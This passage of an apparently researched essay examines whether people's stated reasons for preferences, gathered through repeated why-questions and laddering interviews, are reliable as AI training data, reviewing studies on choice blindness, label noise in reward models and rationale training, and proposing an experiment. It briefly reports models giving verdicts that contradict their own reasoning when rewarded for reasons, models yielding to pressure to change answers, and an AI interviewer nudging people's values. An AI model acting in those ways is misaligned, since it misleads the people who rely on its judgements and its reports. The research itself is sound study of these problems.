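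A developer's usual checks may also miss a shift that many people's answers share. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and often accepted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels even after the majority vote. These annotators were also more confident in their work, though no faster. When Schroeder and colleagues used the influenced labels to score language models, the models appeared to perform significantly better. If an AI interviewer nudged people towards certain values, a model that shared those values could look well aligned for the same reason.

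### Reasons for a response they had rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness in the kind of work that produces AI training data. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset and chose the better response in each pair. After ten of the choices, they had to explain their decision on a new page. The page showed only one response, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." In four of these ten cases, it was the response they had rejected.

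Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people mentioned none. Several language models then sorted the explanations by which response they described, and Wu reports that all the classifications were checked by hand.

| What the person wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| a reason that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
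| a reason that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| something too vague to fit either in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a rival response that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon. The participant praised the rival response for its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

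The 21% is better evidence about invented reasons than the 91%. More than a third of the explanations matched the original choice, which suggests that these people remembered something about it and may have been giving their real reasons. Even the 42 explanations that matched the swapped response may not have been invented. The page asked people to justify the response in front of them, so someone who praised its clear list of steps may have been saying what was good about it. The sorting was also not clear-cut, since a second review reclassified 13 explanations that had seemed to fit the swapped response.

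The swaps were probably harder to notice because many of the choices were close. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some people who mentioned no swaps during the task described them in a questionnaire afterwards, so 91% overstates how many swaps people missed.

These results raise a problem for efforts to clean up written reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues filter out generic, subjective statements and keep concrete ones. A filter like that would drop "Good response. I like it", which one of Wu's participants wrote and which may be an honest account of a weak preference. It would keep the praise for the list of steps, even though that praise describes a response the person had rejected.

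Wu also tested whether language models would do better than people as annotators. Fifteen models, all since superseded, chose between two responses, and Wu then told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But some relied on the explanation they had just written to catch the error. When DeepSeek-R1 first answered with only a letter, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When Wu correctly named a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

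### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 preference labels after flipping some of them at random. Wu measured the signal as the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse response. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the margin in a model with 86 million parameters, and halving it in a model with two billion parameters took 33%. The smaller model's accuracy at picking the better response fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

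Most of this follows from how reward models work. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A, and a developer flips 20% of the labels at random. Then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels favour A. A reward model represents an 80% preference as a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and a 68% preference as a gap of ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The gap nearly halves, so the model is less confident, but it still scores A higher. Wu found the same pattern, with no increase in confident wrong predictions.

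A weaker signal can still do harm. Wu had reward models trained on partly flipped labels choose the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the chosen responses with a model trained on the unflipped labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, when the labels were no better than coin tosses. But the corrupted models' scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

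Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many. When Wu flipped the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 23% of test pairs. Flipping the labels on the closest 30% raised this to 40%. A shared shift in people's values would also mostly affect close pairs, because a small change can reverse which option wins.

Wu swapped the response only after the person had chosen, so the recorded label was still the original choice. The human experiment therefore casts doubt on the justifications but gives no direct evidence about the labels, and in principle all 200 labels could have been correct. Even taken together, the two experiments don't show that annotators are wrong far more often than a reward model can tolerate. Labels would be at risk if annotators had to write their reasons before choosing, as the women in the poster experiment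 did, or if accepting a swap changed their later choices.

Wu also did not train a model on the mistaken justifications. The reward models learned from labels flipped at random, an error that more data can average out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of errors that all shift in the same direction.

### Six answers that become two

In an invented example of a shared shift, six people tell an AI interviewer how they want an assistant to treat them, and the interviewer then asks each person "why?" five times.

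| Person | First answer | Top rung |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | Don't keep a record of what I ask about my health. | freedom |
| Elif | Give me the facts about my treatment and let me decide. | freedom |
| Femi | Don't nag me about my drinking. | freedom |
| Grace | Warn me before I send money to a stranger. | security |
| Hugo | Keep track of my symptoms so that you notice changes. | security |
| Iris | Tell my daughter if I stop replying. | security |

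Each answer in Femi's chain is reasonable, but each has less to do with drinking than the one before. Nagging makes him feel like a child, and he minds that because he wants to judge his own risks, because he knows best what he enjoys, because it is his life, and because he wants to be free.

The first answers distinguish six people and the top rungs only two. In the units of information theory, learning which of six equally likely answers someone gave provides log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and learning which of two they gave provides 1 bit. The loss is more serious when the assistant has to act:

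- Should it keep a record of someone's questions about their health? Dev says no and Hugo says yes. Freedom could favour deleting the record, so that nobody can use it against them, or keeping it, so that they can manage their own care. Security could favour keeping it to catch an illness early, or deleting it in case it leaks.
- Should it say something when a user mentions a third bottle of wine? Femi says no. Freedom seems to agree with him, until someone points out that addiction takes freedom away.
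- Should it stop a payment to a stranger? Grace wants a warning, which leaves the decision with her. "Security" could justify blocking the payment altogether.

A developer who trained an assistant on the top rungs would therefore have to settle these cases some other way, such as by relying on the model's existing habits or another annotator's opinion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes this problem for written principles in general. When principles conflict, or none of them favours either response, whoever applies them has to decide. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply, while "See a doctor" better follows a rule about referring people to experts. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't specify how to trade them off against each other.

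Language models also rank values differently in the abstract than in specific cases. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared how ten models ranked values in a questionnaire and in specific conflicts. When the models had to choose, broad, abstract values tended to fall in the ranking and practical, personal ones tended to rise. So a model that has learned to praise freedom may still act on a different value.

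A detailed enough description of someone's values can still be useful. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used language models to condense examples of a person's ratings into a written profile. The profiles kept over 70% of the information useful for predicting other ratings and did better than demographic facts. But they were based on people's choices in particular cases, not on asking them why. In the invented example, a developer could avoid much of the loss by keeping the whole chain of answers, since "Don't nag me about my drinking" is still at the bottom of it.

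### When reasons improve a model

Training on reasons does not always make a model better. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained language models on 18 tasks, with and without a written reason before each answer. The reasons greatly improved accuracy in mathematics but reduced it on 11 of the 18 tasks, mostly easier ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasons, and the researchers kept only those that led to correct answers, so training on reasons can reduce accuracy even when their conclusions are right. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training on reasons. Only one consistently beat training on labels alone, and that method still trained the model to predict the label directly.

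Results with human reasons are similarly mixed. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with 60,000 pairs of responses with preference labels, 12,000 of which also had human critiques from HelpSteer3. They trained two models in several ways and averaged their scores over seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| imitate the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
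| reward for predicting the label | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| the same, plus a reward for matching the critique (12,000 pairs only) | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| the same, plus an estimate of that reward for the other 48,000 pairs | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating critiques made one model worse and the other better. Rewarding a model for matching them did no better than labels alone, though it used only a fifth of the data. The method in the fifth row comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues, who found that it helped in their own tests. Their paper reports an average of 64.8% with critiques and 61.6% without, but the seven scores with critiques average 63.4%, so the gain was closer to two points than three. They also found that rewarding critiques on some of the data and only labels on the rest did worse than using labels throughout.

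EnGRICH gained about three points over labels alone. It turns each critique into a checklist and scores the model's own critique against it. If the model gets m items right, misses u and gets e wrong, its score is 2m/(2m + u + 2e), so three right, one missed and one wrong would earn 6/9, or 0.67. A more powerful model wrote the original checklists from the human critiques, so its judgement may account for some of the gain. But results improved as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, so the critiques themselves probably helped.

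Wang, Liu and colleagues report larger gains from a similar checklist. Their reward raised one model's average on two difficult tests from 76.8% to 82.9%, and another's from 80.3% to 84.6%. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

Human reasons therefore seem most useful when they point to something in the response that a model can check, such as a missing name or a coding bug. As with the tags for simulated robot drives, such a reason can help whether or not it influenced the annotator. "It respects my freedom" gives the model much less to check. None of these studies trained a model on answers to repeated why-questions or on reasons known to be false, so how much damage distorted values would do is still a guess.

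### If only endorsed reasons matter

A developer could reply that an AI should follow the reasons people endorse, even if something else first moved them. On this view, it doesn't matter if Ruth refused the loyalty app because of the long form and confabulated her concern for privacy. If someone else asks her a week later and she still doesn't want shops to record her purchases, an assistant that protects her privacy serves her well. An assistant that knew only the true cause of her refusal would offer her a shorter form instead.

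The reasons people endorse can help correct what a model learns from their choices. In Wu's experiment, the reward model tended to score longer responses higher even before Wu flipped any labels. Few annotators would say that length alone makes a response better, and a developer who knew which reasons they endorsed could try to remove the effect. Behaviour also isn't always a better guide to people's values than what they say about them. *Value Faces* (2026) argues that when the values people report differ from those they express in conversation, neither set is automatically more authentic.

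This reply succeeds if the developer uses the reasons as instructions for the future, the reasons are specific enough to follow, and the person would still accept them at another time. It fails when the developer uses them to explain past choices, as Wang, Wang and colleagues do. Suppose annotators prefer a response because it flatters them, but sincerely write that it is more accurate. A model trained on both the choice and the reason could learn that flattery is a sign of accuracy. This can happen even though the annotators endorse accuracy, because they are wrong about which response was more accurate.

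The reply also fails when the endorsement depends on the conversation. The people in Rahman and colleagues' study might have endorsed their new priorities if asked immediately, but those priorities had mostly disappeared by the next task. If every interview produced the same brief change, a developer would be training the AI on values that hardly anyone kept after the interview.

Trade-offs are harder still, because most people endorse both freedom and security, and an assistant needs to know how much of one they would give up for the other. If it believes that Ruth turned down the app's discounts for the sake of freedom, when she just disliked the form, it will overestimate how much she would give up for freedom next time, even if she sincerely endorses it.

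## How to test whether a chain of reasons is real

To find out whether Ruth's concern for freedom will outlast the conversation, a developer can ask her again a month later. But her second answer means little unless the developer also knows how she chose before she was questioned, and how much people's answers change over a month without questioning. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on why-chains that measures both.

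### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal, not published practice, although researchers have used most of its parts separately.

1. A week before the interview, participants rate how important several values are to them. They also make 40 choices between supermarket loyalty schemes that differ in their discounts, in what they record about customers and in how hard they are to leave.
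2. At the interview, each participant decides whether to join a real scheme. Half of them, chosen at random, see a short sign-up form and half see a long one. A computer records the decision before anyone asks about it.
3. The computer randomly assigns each participant to answer zero, one, three or five whys about the decision. People with fewer whys answer factual questions about their shopping instead, so that every conversation has the same number of questions.
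4. Before the whys, the interviewer tells half of the people that it is fine to stop when they have nothing to add, and tells the other half that deeper answers are expected. People with no whys hear neither.
5. Straight afterwards, and again four weeks later, everyone rates the values and makes new choices in private. One of these choices takes effect. In the later session, which a different researcher runs, everyone also explains the original decision again.

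In some pairs, both schemes record the same purchases, but only one charges a fee for leaving. A participant who says she wants privacy for the sake of freedom should also mind the fee, because it makes leaving harder. If she only ever avoids the recording, a preference for privacy is enough to describe her choices without mentioning freedom.

Researchers control one possible cause of refusal, the length of the form. Suppose 40% of people refuse after the short form and 60% after the long one. Unless the long form made some people more willing to join, about a third of the refusals in the second group depended on its length. If people in that group talk about freedom as often as those in the first and rarely mention the form, many of their chains leave out something that made the difference. Researchers can't tell from this comparison which chains those are, because any one person might have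 refused either way.

Earlier studies have varied the questions at random. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* compared a chat survey without active probing with versions that asked people either to confirm an answer or to elaborate on it. Freitas and colleagues had some students answer successive whys about improving their health and others successive hows. In a pilot with 66 people, the why group's language scored twice as high for abstractness (0.82 against 0.41). However, the why group had first read an example of a finished chain, which ran from taking part in an experiment up to finding happiness in life, whereas the proposed interview gives no example.

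The four accounts of a top rung predict different results.

| Source of the top rung | Stability | Prediction of new choices | Sensitivity to the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| access to an existing reason | ratings stay where they were, and people give much the same chain four weeks later | the top rung predicts choices from before the interview as well as after it | people name the same values whichever hint they hear |
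| confabulation | ratings stay where they were, but the chain may change or harden into a story | the top rung adds nothing to predictions of earlier or later choices | people may give more answers when told to go deeper, and believe them |
| real change | ratings move after the whys and are still different four weeks later | the top rung predicts later choices better than earlier ones | ratings also move among people who heard that they could stop |
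| demand effect | ratings move towards what the interviewer seemed to want, then move back | the top rung doesn't predict private choices | people name deeper values mainly when told that deeper answers are expected |

The researchers would need all three columns because a real but temporary change and a demand effect would both fade. The real change should also show up in the private choices straight after the interview and among people who heard that they could stop. An answer that people give only after the hint may still be true. If the people who mentioned freedom only when told to go deeper had already been avoiding schemes with a leaving fee, the hint probably helped them report something real.

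Access and confabulation are the hardest to tell apart, because someone who correctly infers a reason she has forgotten would match the first row of the table. Researchers could compare her chain with the guesses of observers who had seen her earlier choices, or secretly swap some of the recorded decisions, but neither test would establish where a correct answer came from. They should also score each reason in the chain separately, since "privacy" might pass tests that "freedom" fails.

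The four-week delay matters because thinking about purposes may briefly change how people choose. Freitas, Langsam and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing oneself in one's choices*, asked 124 students whether Hillary Clinton was qualified to be president. The correlation between wanting her qualities for oneself and thinking her qualified was 0.73 among students who imagined an election two years away, and 0.30 among those who imagined voting that day. The researchers believed that distance in time makes people think more abstractly, and so relate a decision to the kind of person they want to be. If asking why has a similar effect, Ruth's top rung could predict what she chooses that afternoon but not what she normally chooses. But the study varied time rather than asking why, and the large replication by Calderon and colleagues found that distance in time hardly affects how abstractly people think.

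### What would count as a good prediction

An interview can sound revealing without helping to predict a person's choices. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults typed answers to a language model's questions for about an hour, then said what they would do in 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of those decisions correctly with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was correct 40.7% of the time.

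Follow-up questions adapted to each person were no more useful than four fixed ones. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds, predictions were 40.2% accurate with the adapted questions and 39.4% accurate with the fixed ones. An AI auditor then reviewed the wrong predictions on questions with distinct options. In 85% of these cases, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types.

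These interviews covered ten broad areas of life, so a why-chain about a closely related choice might predict better. But any test of why-chains should still compare their predictions with simply guessing the most common answer. If most people avoid fees for leaving, correctly predicting that Ruth will avoid one is no evidence that she was right about her reasons.

### How many people it would take

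Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the group size this requires. If each group has n people and d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations, the estimate of d has a standard error of √(2/n). The true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² = 15.68 / d².

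Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounds the top number to 16 so that people can memorise it, and warns that the result is only a rough guide. For an effect of 0.3 (0.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 2), each group needs roughly 175 people. The unrounded formula gives 174 and the rounded one gives 178.

The proposed experiment has seven groups: one that is asked no whys, and two for each of the three other numbers of whys. That requires 1,225 people at the final session, or about 1,530 at the start if a fifth of them drop out. Combining the groups that heard the same hint gives 525 people on each side, enough to detect an average effect of the hint as small as 4/√525, or 0.17. Testing whether the hint matters more after five whys than after one takes more people, because the test compares two differences. The 16 in the sample-size formula becomes 32, so detecting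 an effect of 0.3 requires about 350 people per group.

An effect of 0.3 may be optimistic. If repeated why-questions had an effect of only 0.08 on people's values, the size of the time effect in the replication by Calderon and colleagues, the experiment would need about 2,500 people per group. A smaller study could easily overestimate or underestimate the effect. *How big a sample do I need?* simulates a true effect of 0.3. The observed averages vary widely in small samples, steady at about 80 people per group and become fairly accurate at 320.

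### Checking for consistency during the interview

Some published methods check for problems as the chain develops, which is useful because interviewers can't run a month-long experiment on every respondent. In Korenini's Consistent Laddering, the respondent rates the same set of items on every rung and says how important each rung is to the one above. A program called CLAD uses the ratings to find steps that don't fit together.

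Suppose Ruth says that privacy matters because it keeps her free, and rates three ways of shopping from 1 to 7 on both.

| | Privacy | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| paying cash | 7 | 7 |
| paper loyalty card | 4 | 4 |
| loyalty app | 1 | 4 |

If Ruth's judgement of freedom rested only on privacy, the columns should match. CLAD measures the mismatch with a score called the error of anticipation. It cubes each gap, adds the cubes and takes the cube root, which gives extra weight to large gaps. It then expresses the result as a percentage of the largest possible mismatch. Ruth's only gap is 3, so her cube root is 3. The largest possible mismatch, six points on all three items, gives the cube root of 648, or 8.65, so her error is about 35%. Her interviewer would ask what else affects her freedom, and she might say that the app lets her skip the queue.

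Korenini's evidence is one interview with a woman who taught Slovene to foreigners and was comparing four textbooks. Her first four ladders all ended at "an efficient way of learning the language", and she said it was self-evident why that was good. An ordinary laddering interview would have ended there. But the error for that rung was 36, and the textbooks' ratings on the rungs below it were very dissimilar, so the interviewer asked her to be more specific. She split efficiency into four things, including learning new words and learning grammar faster, and could then explain why they mattered. The ladders eventually reached acting independently and socialising with others. CLAD showed that she had rated the textbooks almost identically on those two, so the interviewer asked whether they were the same. She said they weren't, because acting independently involves dealing with institutions.

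This interview produced 17 ideas where the ordinary method would have produced five, and the request to be specific seems to have helped. But a longer list of ideas isn't necessarily more accurate. The respondent's reasons may really have ended with her first answer, that efficiency is self-evidently good. A falling error doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either, because a respondent who keeps hearing that her answers don't fit may adjust them until they do. Korenini wants interviewers to ask more when they find an inconsistency, but acknowledges that some people really are inconsistent.

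Consistent Laddering cannot detect an invented story that is consistent. It also requires a network without loops and warns the interviewer when one may be forming. But van Rekom and Wierenga found that people often think two goals serve each other, so an interviewer who removes every loop would sometimes change an accurate answer. The interviews can last more than two hours, long enough for respondents to tire or to work out which answers the program accepts.

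Other signs within an interview are just as ambiguous. In *Snakes versus ladders* (2001), Neimeyer and colleagues laddered 103 students and found that higher rungs took longer to produce and were harder to put into words. Students also rated them as more important. The researchers took this as support for laddering because they expected core ideas to be hard to express. But people would also hesitate and struggle for words if they were making up an answer on the spot.

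### Deciding when to stop

Published methods differ in who ends the chain. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) is a plan for a study that combines laddering with ordinary interviews. The interviewer decides when the whys have reached an "end". The plan assumes that the values found there are fairly stable drivers of what people do, and the proposed experiment would test that assumption.

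A program can instead decide when to end the interview. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes a system in which one language model interviews people about flaws in software designs while another checks the questions. Fixed rules end the interview when the chain contains the required kinds of answer, or when the answers seem to go in circles. The researchers tested the system in 216 interviews with scripted respondents, who moved on to the next answer only if a question built on what they had just said. The system met its own criteria for a proper ending in 214 interviews, but reached the script's final answer in only 175. It had often accepted a brief, vague answer as the end. The other two interviews stopped early because repeated why-questions produced such similar wording that the program wrongly classed it as circular.

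A completed chain is poor evidence that the program stopped in the right place. The test also can't show how the program would treat someone who has no further reason, because its scripts had a final answer. That answer was a change to the software, which is easier to recognise as an ending than a personal value is.

Another option is to fix the number of whys in advance. *Upward Laddering* describes software that shows people two pictures, asks which they prefer and why, then asks why that reason matters and stops. According to its background page, *Advanced*, the limit is there for ethical reasons, because whys can quickly reach core beliefs that people don't want to discuss, and software can't predict when that is about to happen. Stopping early probably also gives people less opportunity to invent reasons, but the page offers no evidence on this. A limit doesn't show whether the first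 answer is already wrong, or undo a change of attitude that the first "why?" caused.

The respondent can also decide when the chain ends. Rietz and Maedche's *LadderBot* (2019) can't recognise the end of a chain, so users type "stop" when they want to move on. This removes the interviewer's judgement, but a user who types "stop" may have run out of reasons or may be bored. KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022) summarises an evaluation of a later version, in which people gave twice as many answers, each about 30% longer. Those figures measure how much people said, not whether they stopped at a real reason.

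### Accepting "I don't know"

Later laddering studies, such as *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools* (2016), still treat a missing answer as a problem to work around. A better rule would be to accept "I don't know" as a complete answer and end the chain there, though this is a proposal rather than established practice. The interviewer would explain this at the start of the interview.

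Some people would admit to having no reason for a judgement if given the option. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues gave this option to people who had made a moral judgement. In one study 20% of a college sample took it, and in another 16% of an online sample did. The figures rise to 32% and 24% if we include people who wrote only an unsupported declaration, such as that the act was wrong.

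Letting people answer "I don't know" can't identify confabulation, because people who confabulate believe they do know. It can also hide real reasons. Royzman and colleagues showed that an interviewer can manoeuvre people into saying they have no reasons, and that these people later take it back. An interviewer who accepts "I don't know" should therefore avoid arguing with the answers that come before it, and should record "I don't know" separately from "I'd rather not say" and "I've nothing to add".

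### What to keep with the reason

*Upward Laddering* stores each choice with both answers, and asks for the choice first so the explanation can't change it. But users can go straight on to another pair of pictures, and someone who has just said she values calm may pick the quieter one to match. Recording the choice first also doesn't show whether the reason given afterwards is true.

Many records contain less than this. In the study of software professionals, the interviewer writes down condensed versions of people's statements during the laddering. An example published with LadderBot shows a user's answers about why they browse the web, but not the questions. One answer is "Maybe the newspaper, but I'd have to buy these", which makes sense only if LadderBot had asked what the user would do without the web. The analysis turns this answer into "cost of access", a consequence of web browsing,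 although the user may never have thought about the price of newspapers until LadderBot asked for an alternative.

A fuller record for a rationale, again as a proposal, would contain:

- the options and the choice, with the time of each
- every question in its exact wording, including any hint about how far to go
- every answer in the person's own words, with any summary or code stored separately
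- who or what asked the questions, including the version of a language model
- who ended the chain, and why
- the person's answers to the same questions some weeks later

With this record, a developer could see whether Ruth brought up freedom herself or agreed when her friend suggested it. The developer could also train a model on only her first answer, or exclude every answer that followed a leading question.

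Even with a complete record, a researcher can't tell a memory from a story the person has rehearsed. If Ruth has told several friends that she refused the app for the sake of freedom, she may give the same chain a month later, almost word for word, with perfectly consistent ratings. The researcher would have to compare the chain with choices she made before she first told the story, and for most people no record of those choices exists.
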